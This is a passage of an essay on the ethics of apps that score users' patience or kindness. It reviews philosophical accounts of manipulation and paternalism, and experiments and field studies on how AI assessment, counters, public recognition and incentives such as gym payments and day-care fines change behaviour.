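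Robert Noggle's account is a trickery account of manipulation. On this view, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, or a desire for something not worth wanting. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred because it defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. In Noggle's original version, the influencer's own standards also determine what counts as faulty.

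Suppose the patience app tells users "You handled that beautifully" after every draft because those who hear it come back more often. This is wrong on both accounts if the company knows many of the drafts are poor. The influence is hidden, because users take the praise for an honest opinion and can't easily find out that everyone gets it. The praise also leaves them with a false belief about their progress. If the app told users the praise was automatic, it would mislead far fewer of them, but the praise would probably lose most of its effect.

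The two accounts differ on shame. Suppose a user misses a day, gets the message "Your coach expected better of you," and can see that it is meant to make her feel guilty. Susser and colleagues hold that open guilt-tripping isn't strictly manipulation, because a person who recognizes an influence can take it into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people commonly count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, although they are hard to miss. Noggle's account handles these cases better because it depends on whether the guilt is appropriate. If the user has just insulted her sister, some guilt is appropriate and a reminder may help her see that, but missing a day of practice hardly calls for any.

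An app that sends its messages openly may still hide how it chooses who receives them. It might send shaming messages only to users whose logs show that shame works on them. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising. The app may also hide its motive. Radim Belohrad argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. That would cover the case of a user who believes the coach shames her to improve her character, when the company is trying to improve its quarterly figures.

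An app can raise a user's score by choosing easy prompts, without sending her any message. It gives her mild notes from friends to practise on, her score climbs from 60 to 75, and she concludes that she has grown. If the company knowingly lets her go on believing this so that she renews her subscription, it is manipulation on both accounts. But people teach almost anything this way, by starting beginners on easy material. Susser and colleagues compare two nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that are meant to influence the outcome. They accept nutrition labels, which help people reflect, but find it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level, which influences people without their noticing. A label showing each prompt's difficulty would let the user judge her own progress.

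Both definitions require an intention, so they fit optimization poorly. An A/B test can select a flattering version because it scores higher, without anyone having decided to flatter. Manipulation is therefore better defined here as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone planned it. And a company that learns why the flattering version won and keeps it anyway does have an intention.

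Another awkward result of Noggle's original account is that a company with extreme views about virtue could escape the charge of manipulation by sincerely believing them. Designers who believed that everyone should feel ashamed of missing a day wouldn't count as manipulators when they shamed people for it, because the shame would be fitting by the designers' own standards.

Manipulation isn't always wrong. Susser and colleagues think it harms autonomy but that a larger benefit could justify the harm. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. Designers of a virtue product have a reason to avoid manipulation even if it doesn't harm users' autonomy. The product is meant to get users to act well for reasons they understand and endorse, and manipulation gets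 them to act for reasons they can't see. Manipulation might start a good habit, but the user would later need her own reasons to keep it up.

### Helping with a goal or supplying one

An app can be honest with its users and still be paternalistic. According to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, one party acts paternalistically toward another when it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because it believes this will promote their good. A general-purpose chatbot that delayed every angry email because its makers wanted users to become more patient would meet all three conditions. The delay wouldn't be paternalistic if the makers wanted only to protect the people receiving the emails. Kindness and honesty largely benefit other people, so a company might defend some of its steering on those grounds.

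Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Suppose a father wants to stop shouting at his son, but in the middle of an argument he tries to turn off the app's 60-second pause. If the app refuses, it overrides his choice of means to serve an end he already has. If a coach tried to make a woman less blunt when she considers her bluntness a form of honesty, it would be giving her an end she doesn't have, which is much harder to justify.

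People who download a patience app have presumably chosen patience as a goal, but they may define it differently than the company does. The father hasn't asked to become gentler with his landlord, so if the app rewards gentleness in every message, the company has added its own goal to his.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who argue for AI that supports flourishing, similarly distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In the first, users ask a system to help them act on deeper goals they have chosen, while in the second, someone else sets or enforces the goals. They compare consented guidance to consulting a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to the client. Anyone who prefers a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

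Anderson and colleagues propose product features for obtaining users' consent. In addition to opting in, users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, referring to the user's stated goals or to evidence. Users could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles, and providers would disclose what each mode is optimized for. Surveys on whether people want to become more moral are relevant to the separate question of how many users would choose to be challenged.

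These features would prevent the clearest cases of imposition. They wouldn't necessarily help the father, because choosing the coach role doesn't let him decide which of his messages count. Nguyen compares this kind of consent to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the user must take all of it or none. Nguyen also argues that consent doesn't fix value capture, because the problem is that a ready-made value fits the person poorly, even if they adopted it willingly.

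Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and the framing of the interface can still steer people. They want these design choices audited. If an app called its modes "Grow" and "Just do it for me", for example, many people would pick the first to avoid feeling lazy.

A company might reply that every mode needs a name and one has to come first on the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of a man on a crowded subway train. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. By the same reasoning, a company that chooses a default because it raises the patience score still has to justify that choice.

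Letting the public write the standard would help only in part. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single institution deciding what flourishing is. They describe a project in which about 1,000 demographically representative participants drafted principles for training one of Anthropic's models. A patience rubric written this way would have more legitimacy than one from a product team. But Nguyen argues that large groups can adopt only values that every member can understand and apply, so more personal meanings are lost even when everyone takes part, a problem Nguyen calls value swamping. Even if the father had a vote, the rubric wouldn't be written with his son in mind.

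### Consent from a later self

The right to overrule the coach at any moment may also defeat its purpose for some users. Nguyen notes that people often buy step counters and language apps to overcome weakness of will. The father might ask at nine o'clock for a pause that he can't turn off at eleven. Holding him to it seems acceptable, because he wants the same thing at both times and has only lost his temper in between.

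Consent is harder to interpret when the product changes what people want. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect assistants to influence "who we want to be and to become". Laukkonen and colleagues likewise regard preferences as unstable because social context and technology keep reshaping them.

Suppose a woman joins the app to stop snapping at her brother. A year later she is calm with everyone, and she no longer cares about the money he owes her. She would have objected to that when she signed up, but now she is content and recommends the app to friends. The company can't easily justify the change by her original consent, because she didn't foresee it, or by her present satisfaction, because the product helped to create it. A product that was good enough at changing values would win its users' approval whatever values it gave them.

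This doesn't show that nobody can consent to a change in values. People take up music, join a religion or have children without fully knowing what they will care about afterwards. Nguyen cites the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, which she describes as trying to acquire a value because you want to become a person who holds it. Aspirants only partly understand what they are aiming at, so partial understanding alone can't invalidate their consent.

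It does mean that a single agreement at the start isn't enough. The app could ask new users what they hope to change and what they don't want to lose, and show them their answers six months later. The woman would see that she had once meant to get her money back, and could consider whether she had forgiven the debt or lost the nerve to mention it. Her earlier answer shouldn't settle the matter, since people who grow often revise their aims. Asking her after a few weeks away from the app would be better still, because neither the score nor the coach would be influencing her daily.

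### Coaches that ask for reasons

A coach can also leave more of the thinking to the user. Philosophers have debated this for artificial moral assistants, AI systems meant to improve people's moral capacities. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) arranges the proposals along a spectrum. At one end, the assistant decides what is right and the user follows. A patience coach that writes the reply itself belongs at this end. Critics object to this approach because there is no agreed moral theory for the assistant to apply, and they worry that people who hand over their moral decisions will lose the ability to make them.

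Giubilini and Savulescu propose an assistant that takes the user's own moral principles and advises, as an impartial observer would, on how to follow them. This avoids much of the paternalism, but Galatolo and colleagues object that it could become an echo chamber. A user who thinks weak people deserve contempt would get help living by that principle. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that some principles must be off limits, but whoever sets the limits is again deciding what is right. The user also still receives an answer without working it out.

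Lara and Deckers suggest a Socratic assistant, which raises relevant considerations and reasons with the user but leaves the decision to her. For the letter to the landlord, the coach might ask what the landlord has promised, what another week without heating would mean, and whether she would find the same letter too harsh if a friend had written it. This design fits Aristotle's conditions better than the others because the user has to understand the situation and choose for herself. It also makes the reasons explicit, although leading questions can pressure her as much as a verdict can.

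Galatolo and colleagues criticize Lara and Deckers for not specifying what kind of reasoning the assistant should use. In their framework, the model starts from abstract values such as loyalty, works out what each requires in the situation, and checks the likely consequences of each option against those requirements. They tested open language models on these skills and found large differences between them. The models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, or inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. Their benchmark measures the model's reasoning, so it can't show whether talking to such an assistant would improve a user's reasoning.

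A company could respond by scoring users' reasoning instead of their drafts, but users would soon learn which considerations earn high scores. Better reasoning also isn't enough for virtue. Aristotle compares people who discuss virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but follow none of the instructions. A user could have a thoughtful conversation with a Socratic coach every evening and still shout at her sister.

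## Experiments on people who know they are being scored

Psychologists and economists can test whether people behave differently when they know they are being scored. They randomly assign people to different scorers, or to being scored or not scored, and compare what the groups do. The experiments closest to the patience app involve job applications, photo captions and fundraising letters, and several use an AI scorer.

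### Guessing what an AI wants

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants on whether people present themselves differently to an AI assessor than to a human one. In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Some read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the rest read that a person would. The instructions did not say what the task was, so they contained no hint of the best approach. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about how they would approach it. Agreement with analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", averaged 6.00 in the AI group and 5.59 in the human group. Agreement with intuitive statements averaged 4.20 in the AI group and 4.82 in the human group.

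The researchers call this the AI assessment effect. They attribute it to a common belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feeling, and participants did rate the AI's emphasis on analysis much higher than the human assessor's (5.79 against 4.19).

Study 3 added a group of people who described themselves with no mention of an assessment. Their analytical score averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. Both assessors moved people away from their ordinary self-description, and the AI moved them more than twice as far. At least four days later, many participants came back, and some faced the other kind of assessor. Those who switched averaged 5.52 under the human and 6.00 under the AI, so the same individuals were changing their answers. If an employer accepted only people scoring above 6, 27% of participants would get in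 under the AI but not under the human. Some of them might have passed the cutoff on a second try with the same assessor, since people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice.

Real job applicants behaved similarly. On the freelancing site Upwork, the team advertised two identical jobs for an event planner, one with an AI assessing the applications and one with a human recruiter. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 among those applying to the AI and 4.02 among those applying to the recruiter. This pilot is weaker evidence than the controlled studies, because the team couldn't fully randomize who received which invitation and people chose whether to apply.

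The best evidence that beliefs about the scorer drive the effect comes from Study 5b, which changed those beliefs. Participants competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. Before ranking, one group had to write down a reason why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they are all placed first and 26 if they are all placed last. The median total was 20 for people assessed by a human, 19 for those assessed by an ordinary algorithm, and 21 for those who had written down a reason. The shifts are small, but they show that people presented themselves as they believed the scorer wanted, rather than simply becoming colder in front of a machine.

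This matters for a score meant to reward warmth. In exploratory measures from Study 3, people assessed by an AI also gave less weight to ethical and social considerations than people assessed by a human. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, warn employers that candidates who play down empathy and creativity also look more alike. Users of the patience app might send the judge drafts that are drier and more argumentative than their ordinary messages. The company could tell them that the judge rewards kindness, but Study 5b suggests that they would then perform kindness, perhaps more of it than they would show a person.

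### Work written for an AI evaluator

Most of those studies asked people to describe themselves, but *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) gave 208 online workers a real task, writing captions for 20 photographs of daily life. The workers knew the captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30% for its photograph would earn a dollar. Half believed ChatGPT would judge the captions, and half believed a graduate student would.

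Workers with the AI evaluator wrote longer captions than the other group, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds against 94. They pasted text into 20.1% of captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. Pasting, a rough sign of help from outside tools, including chatbots, accounts for the difference in time.

Whether the captions got worse depends on the comparison. ChatGPT and human graders both scored every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave the captions written for it lower marks on average, 6.05 against 6.32. The human graders slightly preferred those captions, 5.07 against 4.97, but they also gave longer captions higher marks, about one extra point per 100 characters. The AI group's extra 22 characters should have added about 0.2 points, but its captions scored only 0.1 higher. For captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave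 the AI group lower marks, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

The adjustment for length needs some caution because the evaluator changed how much people wrote, so comparing captions of equal length no longer compares two randomly formed groups. An employer who relied on human grades and ignored length would have seen no decline. The evidence for the change in length and pasting is firmer because it comes directly from the random assignment.

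Almog and colleagues suspect that workers wrote shorter captions for humans because they expected humans to prefer them. If so, the workers were wrong, since the human graders rewarded length even more than ChatGPT did. As with the job applicants, people's behavior depended more on their beliefs about the scorer than on what it rewarded.

A more practical problem for the patience app is that a user can give a rude message to a chatbot, ask for a patient reply and paste it into the draft box. The judge then grades the chatbot's reply, so the user's score may rise on days when she hasn't practised patience.

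### Who makes less effort for an AI

A user's commitment to the goal may affect how she responds to being scored. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 people who agreed to write an appeal for donations to a food bank. The researchers varied whether an AI or a group of people would evaluate the appeal, and whether a good evaluation earned money. They also timed the writing without telling the participants.

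Volunteers who ranked food shortages lower among social problems spent 36 to 40 seconds less on the appeal when an AI would judge it, a drop of 12–14%. Volunteers who cared more about the cause showed no detectable drop. The less committed volunteers' opinion of the AI was mostly no worse than that of the others. Both groups doubted that it could identify a good appeal, but the doubt reduced effort only among the less committed. It explained only about a quarter of the lost time, so something else about writing for a machine probably discouraged them too.

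The team also tested a remedy by truthfully telling some unpaid volunteers that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable the appeal was. These volunteers were about 20 percentage points more likely than others judged by an AI to expect emotional language and anecdotes to win. But they didn't work any harder, and they thought no better of the AI as a judge. Describing the rubric can therefore change what people think they should perform without making them care more about the work.

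Most people who download a patience coach probably resemble the committed volunteers, but if a company gave the app to all its call-centre staff, many of them would not.

In *Undergraduates' Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader*, however, Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave 110 students a short essay task and found no difference in ideas, organization or language between those who expected an AI grader and those who expected a human. A sample of 110 would usually miss an effect as small as the one on Upwork, so the result is mainly evidence against large changes in style.

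### Doing good in front of other people

An app might also show users' patience scores to their friends. Psychologists and economists call the wish to look good to others "image motivation", and a laboratory experiment published in 2009 tested how much this motive contributes to charitable work. Students at Princeton could earn money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes, with each pair of presses adding to the total. Some worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell the room how much they had raised. Some could also earn the same amount for themselves. The table gives the average number of pairs pressed by students working for the Red Cross, which most students on campus admired.

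| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Charity earns money | 517 | 900 |
| Charity and student both earn money | 737 | 814 |

Without pay, an audience raised the students' effort by about three quarters. An audience made no significant difference when the money went to the National Rifle Association, which most of the campus disliked, so the students weren't merely showing off their speed.

Pay raised effort in private. In public, effort fell slightly when students were paid, though the drop could be chance. The likely reason is that onlookers who know a student is being paid can't tell whether she is generous or just wants the cash, so the good deed does less for her reputation. The students in public hadn't reached a physical limit, since others who pressed only for a large cash bonus averaged 1,290 pairs.

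For a patience app, this means a public leaderboard could raise scores a lot without making anyone more patient, because users would be trying to impress their friends. Adding a subscription discount might then achieve little, since friends would wonder whether a high scorer just wanted the discount. The private condition is also the better guide to how someone will treat a stranger on the phone when no one she knows is listening.

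### Rewards, counters and enjoyment

Crowding out is a more serious possibility. Psychologists usually test for it by rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy, then withdrawing the reward and measuring how much they still do it. In a classic example, children who had expected a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time. A 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards tended to reduce this free-choice activity, while praise tended to increase it. Critics such as Judy Cameron and David Pierce, drawing on much of the same literature, argue that the problem arises mainly when people are rewarded just for taking part, and that a well-designed reward can avoid it.

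The food-bank experiment is a useful check because the task was a good deed rather than a game. When humans were judging, pay increased the time people spent on the appeal by about 42 seconds. It didn't reduce the time they spent on an optional extra task or the share of their bonus they gave to the food bank. A week later, Abel and colleagues invited everyone back to write a campaign slogan for no money. Among volunteers with human judges, those who had earlier worked for pay spent about 9 seconds longer on the slogan than those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This roughly tests the effect of withdrawing pay, and it shows no sign of crowding out after one paid task, though months of daily points might have a different effect.

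Seeing a score can affect users' motivation even if the app doesn't pay them. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) examined the effect of simply showing people a count of what they have done. In the first of six experiments, 105 students coloured in shapes for ten minutes, and half saw a running total. Those with the counter finished more shapes, 8.68 against 6.91, but coloured them less creatively and with fewer colours. They also enjoyed it somewhat less, 4.63 against 5.13 on a 7-point scale, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A follow-up with 160 people found a clearer drop in enjoyment, even though the comparison group saw a changing letter that interrupted them just as often.

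Being tracked reduced people's enjoyment even when they had chosen it. Etkin offered one group of students a pedometer for the day, and nearly all accepted. They rated walking as less enjoyable than students whose pedometers she had taped shut, 4.82 against 5.33. In another experiment, she let students choose whether to look at the counter. About 71% looked, and enjoyment in that group fell by about as much as in a group she had asked to look. The step counts are less convincing. In the first pedometer study, they imply about 2,900 steps for a typical student with a visible counter and 1,100 for one without, which seems too large an effect for a number on a cheap device.

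Etkin argues that counting makes a pleasant activity feel like work. She tested this with 310 students who read a book for eight minutes. A page counter lowered enjoyment among students who were given no description of reading (5.19 with the counter, 5.97 without) and among those told that reading was fun and relaxing. Among students told that reading was useful and educational, the counter did not detectably lower enjoyment, which was if anything a little higher.

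That exception probably covers much of what a patience app does. Few people enjoy answering rude messages, and someone who downloads a coaching app already regards the practice as self-improvement. Kindness may be more vulnerable, because a man who enjoys phoning his grandmother could start to find the calls a chore once an app counts them.

After Etkin removed the counter in her last two experiments, people who had seen it did less of the activity than people who never had, and were less likely to choose to continue. She describes tracked activities as becoming "almost like a job" in *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. *Living by the numbers* (Pettinico and Milne, 2017) found that people, especially younger people, expect numbers to motivate them in several areas of life. The findings are compatible because Pettinico and Milne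 studied the motivation people anticipate before they start, while Etkin studied how they felt afterwards. Together they would explain why patience scores could attract new users and still wear them out.

### What people do after the score

A good score might also affect how a user behaves later the same day. One worry is moral licensing, in which people feel free to behave worse after doing something good or being reminded of how good they are. For example, a user who scores 92 on a reply to her boss might then feel entitled to be curt with a waiter.

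The evidence for moral licensing is shaky. In a well-known 2009 experiment, people who wrote about themselves using words for good traits later gave less to charity. Other researchers tried three times to replicate results from that work, once with 940 participants, and failed each time. A meta-analysis of 91 studies found a modest average licensing effect, but the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results. A company should check its own data for licensing, but it has no good reason to assume it will find any.

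Behaviour can also carry over in a better direction. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to teach it fairness. According to Government Technology, they played the same way when they came back two or three days later, even after the researchers told them they were no longer training anything.

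The behaviour outlasted the reason for it, which gives some support to Aristotle's view that practice can turn into habit. However, people may have just repeated what they remembered doing in the same game. They had also originally wanted the AI to be fair, which is a better motive than collecting points. A user who types stock phrases for a discount has no such motive to carry over.

### From one session to six months

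The captioning job took about 75 minutes, the colouring took ten, and the longest gap before a follow-up in any of these experiments was about a week. The experiments could easily detect performance, which starts as soon as people learn who is judging them, but they were too short to detect growth, even if some of the scores had encouraged it.

Months of use could strengthen or weaken these effects. The job applicants had to guess what the AI would reward, while a patience-app user sees a score after every draft. She would probably notice within a few weeks that stressing her logic didn't raise her score, and switch to phrases that did. A counter that spoils a walk on the first day might go unnoticed by the thirtieth, or it might lead her to delete the app.

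Most participants were also working for strangers on tasks they would never repeat. Someone who wants to stop shouting at his son has more reason to practise sincerely, and more to lose if the score misleads him. The experiments offer mixed evidence about how scoring would affect people like him. Volunteers who were committed to the cause kept up their effort under an AI judge, but walkers who chose to wear a pedometer still enjoyed walking less.

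A company can still learn from a short experiment. It could show the score to a random half of its new users, hide it from the rest, and have the judge grade everyone's first-day drafts. People don't become more patient in a day, so if the first group scores 6 points higher, the difference comes from knowing about the score. A later rise of 8 points among users who can see their scores would then be much weaker evidence that they had become more patient.

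## Field experiments that paid for, counted or publicised good behaviour

Field experiments can follow people for months or years, and several have kept measuring after a reward ended. Most concern exercise, energy use or picking up a child on time, rather than patience or kindness. They can still help the maker of a patience app judge what users will do when the points stop.

### Gym visits after the requirement ended

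In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid students to visit a campus gym that their fees already covered, and counted visits using the card reader at the entrance. In their first study, of 120 University of Chicago students, 40 had no gym requirement, 40 received $25 for going once, and 40 received the $25 plus another $100 for going eight more times over the next four weeks.

The second study had 156 students at the University of California, San Diego. All of them earned $175 for attending three sessions over about five months, where the researchers took body measurements. One group also had to visit the gym once during the first month, and another had to visit eight times. Because everyone received the same pay, extra income couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The table gives average visits per week before and after the month of required visits. The averages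 after that month cover 7 weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego.

| Requirement | Chicago, before | Chicago, after | San Diego, before | San Diego, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| One visit | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Eight visits | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.52 | 1.46 |

Eight visits roughly doubled later attendance in Chicago and nearly tripled it in San Diego, while a single visit made little difference. Attendance did not clearly decline before the data ended with the academic year.

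Students weren't paid for changes in their body measurements, so these served as a held-out measure. Over 20 weeks, students in the eight-visit group lost 0.3 kg on average, while those with no requirement gained 0.6 kg. Part of that gap comes from the comparison group's weight gain, but it suggests that the students weren't just swiping their cards and leaving, or replacing runs with gym visits.

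The whole gain came from students who had been going to the gym less than once a week. In San Diego, 26 of the 49 such students in the eight-visit group became regulars. The group's 11 existing regulars cut back by 0.2 visits a week, while regulars in the other two groups went slightly more often. With so few people this could be chance, but it is consistent with crowding out. Students who never went had little motivation to lose, and their attendance couldn't fall below zero. If the pattern holds for patience, points would help short-tempered beginners most and might discourage people who were already trying.

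Charness and Gneezy explain the lasting gain as habit, using a model by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. In the model, past sessions build up a stock that wears away at a rate δ, and the stock affects how much a person gets out of the next session. An activity is habit-forming when

(σ + 2δ) × U_cS > −U_SS

Here σ is how strongly the person favours the present over the future, U_cS is how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more session, and −U_SS is how quickly the value of additional stock declines. Roughly, a habit forms if doing something makes doing it again sufficiently more rewarding. An unfit student may hate the first visit but like going by the ninth, which would explain why paying for one visit had so little effect.

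### Fifty-four programmes for gym members

Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested something closer to what an app can do, comparing 54 four-week digital programmes among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. In the simpler programmes, according to CBS News, members planned their workouts, got a text message half an hour beforehand, and earned points worth about $0.22 for each visit. Others paid more, including one that offered $1.79 for a visit at the planned time and $0.90 for any other visit, according to Collins's *Megastudy scepticism*. The control group got only a $1.08 credit at enrolment, about what members could expect to earn in most of the programmes.

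During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most effective one paid a bonus, about $0.09 according to CBS News, for coming back after a missed workout. The researchers tracked visits for another ten weeks, Ventura Breeze reported, and only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after they ended.

The other 92% of programmes may still have had lasting effects too small to detect. Each programme had about 1,100 members on average, and gym attendance varies a lot from person to person. If a programme raised visits by 9% and a third of that gain lasted, the remaining 3% increase would be very hard to detect. Among the programmes that worked while they ran, Milkman and colleagues found that about the same proportion of the original effect lasted as in earlier research. Small incentives seem to produce small gains that partly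 last.

Impartial judges in the study also failed to predict which programmes would work best, so a company has reason to distrust its own favourite idea. Luck has probably inflated the measured effect of the top programme too, as it would for the best of 20 versions of the patience coach.

### Steps after the cash stopped

Payment can also leave people less active than they would have been without it. In *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*, Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues randomly assigned employees in Singapore to one of four groups. One group got nothing, one got a Fitbit, and two got a Fitbit plus a reward for meeting weekly step goals, which was cash for one group and a donation to charity for the other. According to HealthDay (2016), the year-long trial followed 800 full-time workers from 13 employers, recording how much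 they moved as well as their weight, fitness, blood pressure and quality of life.

Halfway through the year, workers earning cash were moving more than those without a tracker. After the payments stopped, they became less active than people who had never been offered money, according to Medicine Matters. The trial found no evidence that the trackers, with or without rewards, raised activity enough to improve health.

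In a commentary on the trial, Courtney Monroe suggests that money may have kept workers from developing their own motivation to exercise. The result fits that explanation, but workers might also have seen exercise as a paid task that ended with the payments. Because the trial withdrew cash, it can't show what would happen if an app took away a score that had never been worth money.

The Chicago students kept going to the gym after their payments ended, but the Singapore workers did worse. This may be because most of the students who gained had barely used the gym before, whereas the workers already walked and had their own reasons for walking, which a payment can displace. But the two groups also differed in age and occupation, and a gym visit is easier to turn into a weekly routine than a step total. We can't tell from the trials which of these differences matters most.

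### Energy savings that outlasted the letters

The longest-lasting effect comes from a programme that did not pay participants. The company Opower mailed more than six million American households home energy reports comparing their energy use with that of other households. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) used experiments within the programme to study energy use while the reports were arriving and after they stopped.

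Households quickly cut their energy use after each of the first few reports, then slipped back. These swings became smaller as more reports arrived. When the reports stopped after two years, the savings faded by only 10–20% a year. At that rate, 51–73% of the savings would remain three years later. Households that kept receiving reports were still responding to them after two years.

Because of the early swings, a company that removed a score after the first month to see what remained might find that users slipped straight back, and conclude that the good behaviour would never last. The same test after two years could give a different result.

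Savings may persist because people have formed habits, such as switching off lights, or because they have changed their equipment, such as by buying an efficient fridge, which saves electricity without anyone thinking about it. Electricity meter readings can't distinguish savings due to habits from savings due to equipment.

A patience app could produce the same kind of lasting result. Suppose a user sets her email program to hold every message for ten minutes before sending. Her colleagues would still receive fewer angry emails long after she deleted the app and lost her score. This benefit is real, but it isn't growth, because she may be just as quick to shout at her brother over dinner. Even an effect that lasts for years is evidence of growth only if it also appears in situations where the equipment can't help.

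### A fine that made parents later

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that an incentive can backfire and that ending it may not undo the harm. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The table shows late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the averages for each centre.

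| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that charged the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never charged it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The further rise in the last four weeks could be chance.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't decide between them from their data. One is that parents had reason to be careful before the fine, because the contract didn't specify what would happen to people who were often late. When the fine was introduced, parents learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew that after the fine was removed.

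The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before the fine, they thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse. Once the extra time had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without guilt. To explain the last four weeks, this account must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity even after its price drops to zero.

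A related experiment of theirs suggests that a tiny payment can be worse than none. Students who earned 0.10 shekels for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students who had heard nothing about pay for answers.

Later evidence for the day-care result is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design at ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness again rose under the fine, most in families that were already often late. This time it rose significantly further after the fine ended.

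Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, got the opposite result in an online survey that described the situation to people. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would go back to their old habits once it ended. There was very little crowding out. But a parent who imagines a fine may not foresee how paying one will feel, so the two field studies are better evidence of what parents do.

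A French town also had more success with fining late parents. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced fines at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the money it cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort.

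Both explanations of the Haifa result fit this outcome. The threat of exclusion meant parents risked something worse than the fine, and the talk about staff kept punctuality a matter of consideration for others. But the study compares one year with the next, so something else may have changed. The fine also stayed in force, so nobody knows whether parents would have stayed punctual without it.

A patience app that deducts points for rudeness could lead users to treat it as something they can exchange points for. If an insulting reply loses her 30 points, a user who has had a terrible day may decide that telling her brother what she thinks of him is worth it. Without the score, she might have held back because it would hurt him. The French case suggests that the app would do better to mention her brother than the points.

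### What pride and shame cost

Some rewards consist only of other people's attention. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) tested public recognition at a YMCA, a community gym, by letting participants see one another's attendance. They also tested it in experiments where people worked for charity. Recognition increased the desired behaviour in every experiment, much as an audience did for the Princeton students who pressed keys for the Red Cross.

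The experiments' main contribution is to put a money value on how recognition feels. They ask people how much they would pay to have their performance made public, or to keep it private, at different levels of performance. Someone who expects to be proud of 20 visits might pay to have them announced, and someone who expects to be ashamed of two might pay to keep them quiet. In all the experiments the payoffs were highly unequal, with high performers gaining significantly from recognition and low performers losing significantly.

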